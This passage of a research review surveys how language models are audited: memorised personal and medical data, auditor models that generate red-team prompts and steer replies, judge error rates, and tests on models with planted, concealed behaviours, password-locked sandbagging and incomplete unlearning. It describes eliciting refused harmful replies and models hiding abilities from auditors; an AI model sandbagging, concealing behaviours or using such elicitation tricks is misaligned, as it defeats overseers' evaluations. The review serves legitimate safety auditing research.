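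Some of the completions may also be good guesses. The researchers excluded repetitive passages, but they did not run the test on comparable text that could not have been in VaultGemma's training data. GPT-2 provides a rough comparison, because it was not trained on the Pile and performs about as well as VaultGemma on general tests. Ozdayi and colleagues measured a rate of 1.9 per cent for GPT-2 on this benchmark. If guessing accounts for about 2 of VaultGemma's 7.6 percentage points, most of its exact matches are still memorised text.

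### Two hits in 200 queries

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 simple queries asking for personal details. In two cases (1 per cent), a web search confirmed that the answer matched a real person. This is much weaker evidence than the benchmark result.

The researchers made the 200 queries from six sentence templates and ten common first names, which allows at most 60 different prompts. They used greedy decoding, which gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated, so the two hits could be one answer counted twice. Even if all 200 queries had been independent, two hits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

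The web search shows only that a person exists, which does not establish that the model memorised anything about them, because a common first name, a plausible surname and a large employer will sometimes match somebody. In their published example, the researchers confirmed the person's name and employer and that the email address existed, but checked only the country code of the phone number. They state that the result is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. They also did not report the same queries for a model trained without differential privacy, so the 1 per cent does not show whether privacy training made a difference.

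Invented details may be a particular problem with models like VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma's factual accuracy with that of Gemma 3 1B on three sets of topics. VaultGemma averaged 43.2, 39.5 and 22.0 per cent, against 51.9, 50.4 and 26.6 per cent for Gemma. If VaultGemma is also less accurate about people, an auditor who counted everything that looked like personal data could conclude that the more private model leaks more.

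### Health records

The same questions apply to medical models, whose data is more sensitive. For the Yale study *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 hospital records in which they had deliberately left identifying details. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6 to 54.8 per cent. The model also reproduced 3,192 protected details across 10,000 outputs, and the researchers checked each one against the patient's record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

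A hand check of 200 outputs that resembled the records found 128 more sensitive items. Of these, 30 were identifying details that the detection software had missed, and 98 were items outside the standard definition, such as a history of substance use. Software that removes names and dates before training would therefore leave some sensitive information in the data.

The total of 3,192 may include ages that the model guessed correctly rather than memorised. The figures for longer passages are better evidence of memorisation because they include a comparison with the original model, which had not seen the records. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3 per cent of cases, and the original model never did. Given 500 tokens, the fine-tuned model did so in 28.2 per cent of cases and the original model in 7.2 per cent. The original model's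 matches probably come from standard phrases and text that repeats within a record.

It is harder to tell whether a model has memorised a diagnosis than a name, because a good medical model is supposed to infer diagnoses. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives tuberculosis as an example. A model can reasonably infer it from weight loss and a cough, but if it suggests tuberculosis for a patient with only high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be recalling that patient's record.

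One test used a model trained on hospital records made up of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of written notes. The model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis with enough confidence to count when it was given only a patient's age. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients, and 72 per cent of those predictions were correct.

The researchers tested whether such predictions came from memory by changing the patient's age and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. If a small change in age makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorised that patient's record. In the two cases they describe in detail, the model made the same prediction for patients of similar ages, which suggests it was using general medical patterns. The test is only a rough guide, because some illnesses depend on age and a model might still match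 the prompt to a memorised record when the age is wrong.

Comparing patients in the training data with patients who were left out gives a clearer answer. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model with 49.5 million weights trained on the coded records of 228,508 patients. They chose 300 training patients and 300 unseen patients, all diagnosed with depression. For each patient, they gave the model just enough of the record to distinguish that patient from any other patient in the training data, left out the diagnosis, and sampled 20 continuations.

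At the model's best stage of training, 982 of the 6,000 continuations for training patients mentioned depression, as did 1,010 of the 6,000 for patients who were not in its training data. The model also gave the diagnosis in 11 to 12 per cent of continuations for similar patients whose records did not contain it. The test therefore found no sign that the model revealed training patients' diagnoses from memory.

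Stibbe and colleagues gave the model 320 to 400 tokens of a patient's record and had it predict the next 100. It did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients in its training data than on other patients. In a separate test, they added random labels (canaries) to each patient's record and also found weak signs of memorisation.

These results are compatible with the Yale findings. The Yale model had about 160 times as many weights, and it learned from less than a twentieth as many patients and from written notes with names and dates. Any of these differences could explain why it reproduced so much more.

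## How do auditor models find toxic and harmful outputs?

An auditor testing for memorised text can start from a known passage or record, but auditors usually don't know in advance which questions will provoke toxic replies. Researchers therefore have one language model write large numbers of test questions and another score the replies. This finds many failures that human testers miss. However, the scoring model makes mistakes, and a list of failures does not show how often they would happen in normal use.

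### Half a million questions

DeepMind researchers introduced this approach in 2022 in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The researchers tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion weights, and also used Gopher to write the questions. To judge the replies, they trained a version of Gopher with 1.4 billion weights to recognise offensive ones.

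Gopher generated half a million questions that might open a conversation, and the judge marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive. Only 2.3 per cent of the questions were offensive, against 36 per cent of those that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset, so the automated test found failures that a polite user could run into. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in the human testers' dataset.

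Some of the offensive text came from the training data. One joke about dyslexic people appeared there 546 times. The researchers also found that 1,709 replies (about 0.3 per cent) shared at least 13 consecutive words with a training document. A match that short can be a common saying, and in 106 cases the question had asked for a quotation. But in 821 of the replies, the matching words appeared only once in the training data, so they are unlikely to be common sayings.

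When asked for a phone number in another 100,000 questions, the chatbot gave 2,790 different numbers, of which 479 were in the training data. About 200 of those 479 belonged to helplines. The chatbot almost always gave the rarer numbers in the wrong context, for example as its own, which could lead to unwanted calls to a real person.

When the auditor model kept trying to provoke the chatbot, the chatbot gave offensive replies more often as the conversation went on, especially after it had already given some. An audit limited to single questions would miss some of these replies.

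### Why an auditor model repeats itself

The DeepMind researchers also trained Gopher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of offensive replies rose to over 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. Most of the questions therefore tested the same weakness.

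*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* explains why reward alone has this effect. The hundredth version of a successful question gets the same reward as the first, so the reward doesn't favour trying new ones. Once the model has found a few questions that work, training keeps making them more probable, until the model writes little else. Sampling the questions more randomly makes them more varied, but much less so than rewarding novelty directly.

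The researchers therefore added two rewards for novelty, one based on wording and the other on meaning. Both are lower the more a new question resembles any of the earlier ones, so the model has to keep trying new kinds of questions. The full reward also includes a bonus for randomness and a penalty for drifting away from natural language. On two models trained to follow instructions, this method found more toxic replies than earlier methods did, using more varied questions.

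The auditor model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million weights. It found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model about 50 times larger. Meta had trained the larger model to avoid toxic replies and had measured a toxicity rate of 0 per cent on a standard set of prompts.

The true number is probably lower than 196. The paper's main text shows four of the replies, all polite in tone. In one, the model tells the user that becoming a doctor is not realistic because the user is a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94 per cent probability of being toxic. Another reply denies that college football is a real activity. Only one of the four, which claims that a Chinese cook has no personal life, could reasonably count as insulting. An auditor model rewarded by a classifier can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the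 target's weaknesses.

### Investigator models

An auditor may want to know whether a model can be brought to show one particular behaviour, not just toxicity in general. Li and colleagues train a model for this purpose, which they call an investigator. Getting a reply to a prompt is easy, but finding a prompt that leads to a given reply is hard. Their training uses this difference:

1. **Reversal.** The researchers give the target model many ordinary prompts and record its replies. They then swap the two and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. In one experiment they used a million pairs.
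2. **Preference training.** The investigator proposes several prompts for the same reply. The researchers check which prompts make the target most likely to give that reply, and train the investigator to prefer those.
3. **A penalty for old strategies.** Preference training tends to settle on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the desired text. The researchers therefore run it several times, each time lowering the reward for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would probably have written.

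The aim is to find prompts that work, differ from each other and read like natural language. As a formula, the investigator should maximise

average of log P(reply | prompt) + β₁ × variety − β₂ × unnaturalness

P(reply | prompt) is the probability that the target generates the desired reply when given the prompt. Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many different prompts. Unnaturalness is high when the target assigns the prompts a low probability. β₁ and β₂ set the weights of variety and unnaturalness.

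The penalty made the prompts more varied. In a test on web text, entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.40 after preference training, then rose to 1.43 when the researchers combined the investigators from four rounds. The best prompts from the combined set also worked better than the best from preference training alone.

When a behaviour is described in words, one model writes a reply that would fit the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that leads the target to give that reply. Li and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with an investigator of the same size. They first tested for hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, using 3,600 wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. The investigator got the target to support 85 per cent of them. In a test of aberrant behaviours, it succeeded with 81 per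 cent of 3,804 descriptions from a diagnostic manual of mental disorders. The method also drew out harmful replies that the target would normally refuse to give, in most cases even when the investigator had only 1 billion weights.

The 85 per cent is the share of misconceptions for which at least one of the investigator's 25 attempts succeeded, so it does not mean that most of the target's replies were false. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7 per cent would produce this result. The later training steps added little here. After reversal alone, the investigator succeeded with 82 per cent of the hallucinations and 76 per cent of the aberrant behaviours.

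Some of the successes are debatable. One of the wrong answers was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story. This counted as a hallucination, though many readers would call it fiction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results exploited weaknesses in the judge.

### An audit of four small models

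Most auditor models vary only the questions they ask. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) also influences how the target model's replies are chosen. It builds on BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool from 2025 that needs only a short description of a behaviour. BLOOM's auditor model works out what the behaviour involves and invents scenarios in which it might appear. The auditor then plays the user in a conversation with the target and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

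The new method, WILT, lets the auditor model see the scores of earlier conversations and revise its approach. It also adjusts the target's output scores to steer its replies towards the behaviour, much as proxy-tuning does. This could make the target write things it would never produce by itself. To limit this, WILT rules out tokens that the unaltered model would almost never choose. When selecting conversations to report, Skapars and Manino also aimed to keep the average token probability under the unaltered model at least as high as with plain BLOOM.

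They tested four open models with 3 to 4.5 billion weights on eight behaviours: racial bias, political bias, support for delusions, encouragement of self-harm, dangerous medical advice, deception, resistance to being shut down and a fixation on goblins. The goblin fixation, a harmless quirk that ChatGPT once showed, served as a control. Each test used 100 scenarios with three exchanges per conversation.

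In Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for encouragement of self-harm rose from 51 to 100 per cent of the maximum. Plain BLOOM used the same computing time to generate eight conversations per scenario and pick the best. WILT did better than plain BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The two exceptions were deception and encouragement of self-harm in Gemma 4 E4B, where WILT's gains on the other behaviours were small.

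These percentages are average scores for the selected conversations, so a score of 51 per cent does not mean that Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm in half of its conversations, let alone in half of those with real users.

A weak search can also make one model look safer than another when it is not. With plain BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B scored over 30 points lower than Llama 3.2 3B on delusions, self-harm and medical advice. With WILT, the two models scored about the same on delusions and self-harm, and Qwen scored 11 points higher on medical advice.

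WILT needs the target's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on a service that returns only text. The scenarios are also artificial, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### How large the auditor has to be

The auditor models in these studies range from a fiftieth of the target's size to several times larger.

| Study | Weights in auditor model | Weights in target model | Auditor compared with target |
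|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* | 280 billion | 280 billion | Same size |
| *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* | 137 million | Up to 7 billion | Down to about 1/50 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 or 8 billion | 8 billion | 1/8 or same size |
| Skapars and Manino | 26 billion | 3 to 4.5 billion | About 6 to 9 times as large |

A small auditor model can find failures in a larger target. The DeepMind researchers also report that smaller versions of Gopher worked as question writers, and Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, built a similar test with smaller, publicly available models. But the studies used different targets, judges and definitions of success, so it is unclear how much a larger auditor would add. Skapars and Manino point out that an auditor model can only test scenarios it can generate, which may matter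 more for deception than for insults. Nobody knows how many failures these auditors missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant behaviours in a model.

### When the judge is wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies to harmful requests. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the replies that people had not labelled harmful in one set, and 3.9 per cent in the other.

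A judge can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms. One of the other judges agreed with the human labels 85.5 per cent of the time on the second set. But people had labelled only 73 of its 330 replies as harmful, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed 78 per cent of the time. Mu's figures imply that this judge flagged 85 replies, of which 30 were false alarms.

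False alarms matter most when harmful replies are rare. The share of replies that a judge flags is

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

The detection rate is the proportion of harmful replies that the judge catches. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4 per cent of harmless ones. If it flags 5 per cent of the replies in an audit, only about 1.2 per cent of all the replies are harmful, and nearly four in five of the flagged replies are false alarms. To correct for these errors, an auditor needs people to label a sample of replies from the same audit, because a judge's error rates can vary with the kind of text.

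In the first test of the Gopher chatbot, the judge flagged 3.7 per cent of replies as offensive. A judge with a false positive rate of 3.9 per cent would flag more than that even if none were offensive. The Gopher test used a different judge, and the published examples include real insults, so it did find real failures. But without knowing how often its judge was wrong, nobody can say what share of the 18,444 flagged replies were offensive.

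Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 4 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has about a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 25 harmless replies. Li and colleagues allowed 25 attempts per behaviour, so judge errors could account for part of their 85 and 81 per cent.

One inexpensive check is to score the outputs again with a second judge. Skapars and Manino did this for the self-harm conversations, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. WILT's average fell from 100 to 94.1 per cent and plain BLOOM's from 51.0 to 44.3, so the gap between them stayed about the same. But the lead of another tested method over plain BLOOM shrank from 14 points to less than 1. The original judge had also helped to select the conversations, so any that it mistakenly scored too high were more likely to be included.

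A judge's scores also depend on its instructions. In the same study, the judge for delusions gave conversations about self-harm an average score of 76 per cent, probably because its criteria were too loose.

Judges also miss some harmful replies, and an auditor who reads only the flagged replies won't see the ones they missed. The DeepMind researchers suggest lowering the threshold for flagging, which catches more harmful replies but also produces more false alarms. People or other classifiers can then check the flagged replies.

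### From an example to a rate

One reply, even if everyone agrees it is toxic, does not show how often the model produces toxic replies. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) measured this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* by running 1,000 prompts 100 times each on two open models. The prompts came from a public collection that includes some known to provoke toxic text.

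Most of the prompts never led to a toxic output. One produced toxic outputs in 27 of 100 samples with Llama 3.1 8B but only 3 of 100 with OLMo 2 1B, and another did so in 19 of 100 with both. The average over all prompts for OLMo was 0.6 per cent, but an average can be that low even when a few prompts have much higher rates. A tester who sampled each prompt only once would have had a 73 per cent chance of seeing no toxic output from the worst prompt for Llama.

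The 27 per cent is also an estimate from only 100 samples, compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 37 per cent. It is more likely to be too high than too low, because it was the highest count among many prompts and chance probably raised it.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often it produces toxic outputs. A third prompt led to 9 toxic outputs in 100 with Llama, but to none when the researchers masked its first word, "Under". Some of that difference may be chance, but auditors cannot assume that a rate measured for one prompt will hold for a similar one.

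Inferring a rate from a steered reply is even harder. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies they had to sample for the best one to score as high, on average, as a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this took between 11 and 898 samples. In Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and encouragement of self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching the steered replies took 63 samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to how rare a behaviour is. Angell and colleagues also sample from an altered model, but they correct for the alteration and so obtain a rate.

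Developers also need to know about prompts that nobody has tried yet. Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how risky the worst queries will be among a much larger number. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour. They then look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, the highest values roughly follow

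−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The researchers find the constants C and k by fitting the formula to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent. The left side of the formula then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and it should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach about 0.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

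Jones and colleagues use these forecasts to estimate three kinds of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of n queries shows the behaviour when the model answers each once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

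The forecasts were tested on several Claude models, using questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries of the worst-query risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the measured value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the numbers of queries tested, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Underestimates matter most for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

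Each forecast depends on only the ten highest values, so a different sample of test queries could change it considerably. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, so it does not cover people who adapt their questions to the model's replies or a new trick that spreads after release. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of having a judge assess full replies. A judge's errors would also affect forecasts based on its scores, and a few false alarms among the ten values could make the predicted risk much too high.

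## How well do elicitation methods work when the hidden content is known?

An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the tools missed something. Researchers therefore also test their tools on models in which they have hidden an ability, a behaviour or a fact, so that they can count the misses. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained one model to give hints about a secret word. This setup is imperfect because a tester can sometimes guess the word from the hints.

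### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so an elicitation method works fully if it reaches the same score without the password.

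They locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Then they fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

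Unlocking one ability often unlocked others. Examples from one area of maths restored performance in all the others, and when the researchers had locked a model on both code and maths, examples from one also helped with the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although separate passwords also made the locks weaker. But examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. An auditor does not know which subjects are locked, so examples from a single subject may not be enough.

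The method worked less well when the examples were poor. Locked models given answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B. But they often scored far below their level with the password, however many examples they received. Auditors could face this problem when a model's abilities exceed those of human experts, because nobody could write good examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code but did worse on maths, where the locked model's answers were so rarely correct that there was little to reward.

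A lock created by fine-tuning may also be easier to remove by fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on simple number puzzles, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as for models locked afterwards, though the number was still small. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses another lock meant to be harder to break, in which training also changes the model's internal computations when the password is missing.

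### Restoring an ability without detecting the lock

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Detecting that a model is hiding an ability is a different task from recovering the ability. The study set up a contest between two teams at the AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find out which ones.

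The detecting team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the locked models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

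A single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both locked models. The same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score was not proof of hidden ability. Examples of tasks on which the locked models already performed normally did not help, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' result for unlocked subjects.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a way to remove possible sandbagging before a test, even if no one has detected any. Their contest had one detecting team and only ten models, including five from a practice round, so it cannot give reliable error rates.

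### Finding a planted behaviour

An auditor looking for unwanted behaviour has a harder task, because there may be no test score to restore. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different tools help with this, using 56 target models built for the purpose. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to other users.

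The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, either by only rewarding good replies or by also penalising revealing ones. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

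The auditor model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

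| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Auditor fixes the start of the reply, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
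| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to write many varied inputs at once. Without the helper model, the auditor used the same techniques badly or not at all. The auditor never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Steering towards honesty means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. This hindered the auditor because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time on false leads. Other tools that examine or change a model's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest targets.

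Plain-text continuation succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs on average, but the rate varied widely between targets. It was 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. The tool may do well on document-trained models because it has them produce the same kind of text that planted the behaviour. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and penalised for revealing replies, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

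These success rates also give little information about false alarms. Every target had a planted behaviour, and a run could count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An auditor who did not know the answer would have to investigate all ten, and would also get ten guesses about a harmless model.

### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

An auditor can add an adapter that makes the target model describe its hidden behaviour, instead of searching for that behaviour from outside. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model described its own when asked. They then added the adapter to models outside its training set. On AuditBench, an auditor with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in their comparison.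 The real lead may be much smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0 per cent for plain-text continuation.

The adapter often falsely reports behaviours, usually ones from its own training. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' study, 33.0 per cent of the answers mentioned sandbagging. But so did 15.8 per cent of the answers from AuditBench models, none of which had been trained to sandbag.

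Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a separate adapter for each target model, using the developer's fine-tuning data. They compare the model's internal activity on this data and on neutral text, and take the average difference as a sign of what the model learned. They then train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers general questions about itself, with a penalty to keep the answers in clear English.

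The researchers tested both kinds of adapter on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven planted behaviours, plus one control with nothing hidden. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. For the control, the answer had to mention its only trained trait, a tendency towards thorough replies.

The new adapters averaged a hit rate of 66 per cent, and the shared adapter 39 per cent. The shared adapter was also erratic, scoring 100 per cent on a model that put French phrases into English replies and 0 per cent on one that switched entirely to French after a hidden trigger. Of all answers, 29 per cent with the new adapters and 59 per cent with the shared one reported a distinctive but wrong behaviour. When human raters checked the labels, the improvement shrank from about twofold to between 1.3 and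 1.7 times.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested one model at five stages of its training to check whether the report simply repeated what the training data contained. The hit rate was at most 8 per cent before the model had properly learned to switch to French, although the adapter's training used the same data. The rate rose above 50 per cent once the model had learned the behaviour, so the report seems to depend on what the model has learned.

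The method requires the target's weights and its fine-tuning data, which outside auditors rarely have. Kutsyk and Zieliński did not run it on AuditBench, so their 66 per cent figure cannot be compared with the success rates there.

### Facts that a model was meant to forget

Auditors can run a similar test for facts on models that have been through unlearning, because they know what somebody tried to remove. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (December 2026).

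Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove its knowledge of two of them, covered by 40 questions. An auditor model with 8 billion weights reworded each question in eight general styles and tried again when an attempt failed, giving 320 results per unlearning method. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

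| Unlearning method | Forgetting score on ordinary questions (1 is best) | Recovered by the auditor model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The forgetting score measures how closely a model resembles one that never learned the facts. SimNPO's score is almost perfect, yet the auditor model's recovery rate with SimNPO was only about 13 points lower than with no unlearning. The headline figure of 84.3 per cent is for RMU, which also had the lowest forgetting score.

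These rates probably overstate how many facts the models still held. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the model invented jobs for an author's parents and got both wrong, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. The judge also gave a correct answer 0.190, which was too low to count.

Some of the facts are easy to guess. The researchers' main example of a recovered fact is that an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen these facts would also get some answers right, and the judge would accept some of its wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues do not report the recovery rate for such a model, which greatly affects what the results mean. If the rate were 10 per cent, NPO's drop from 87.5 to 72.8 per cent would be about a fifth of the largest possible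 drop, but if it were 70 per cent, the same drop would be more than four fifths.

The researchers also translated the plain questions into seven other languages, and only 2.95 per cent of the replies counted as leaks. But this figure is not comparable with the others, because here they measured word overlap, which may miss a correct answer in another language.

Other experiments give clearer evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place. Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered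 correctly before unlearning. An auditor who can see output probabilities could therefore find knowledge that the models' chosen answers do not show.

The same news report describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught the models the tested facts, so most of those facts must still have been in the models.

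### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these success rates could be higher than the methods would achieve on ordinary models if planted content is easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which narrow fine-tuning changed only a small, easily recognised part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may leave less obvious traces. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do well on the hidden tasks, which they say may have made those abilities easier to bring out.

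Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters on two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviour was added to the model after the adapter's training, 22 and 26 per cent of the answers described it correctly. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. The second case is closer to an audit of a model's long-standing habits, although both behaviours were still planted.

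Planted content can also be harder to find. The team that built Taylor and colleagues' locked models was trying to fool the auditors, and AuditBench trained its models to conceal their behaviour. A fault that arises by accident may not be hidden in this way.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models with planted secrets. The censored models often give false answers but occasionally give correct ones, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 such subjects and took the 90 test questions from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They then used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good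 answer might mention.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26 per cent of these facts in ten ordinary replies per question, and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the additional facts must have come from the model. Two prompting methods also worked on much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. Methods developed on planted content can therefore work on content that nobody planted for a test.

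Having the target write the user's messages, combined with a helper model, was the second-best technique on AuditBench. But when Casademunt and colleagues tried a version of it on two Qwen3 models, the replies were less honest than in ordinary chat. An auditor who chose tools by AuditBench results alone could have picked one that did not work on these models.

Natural examples also make it harder to count misses. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from a different model, so the 27 per cent that Qwen did not reveal may include facts it never learned as well as facts it still withholds. They also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so their results are weaker evidence about facts that a model never reveals in ordinary use.

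## When does reproduced text show that a model memorised it?

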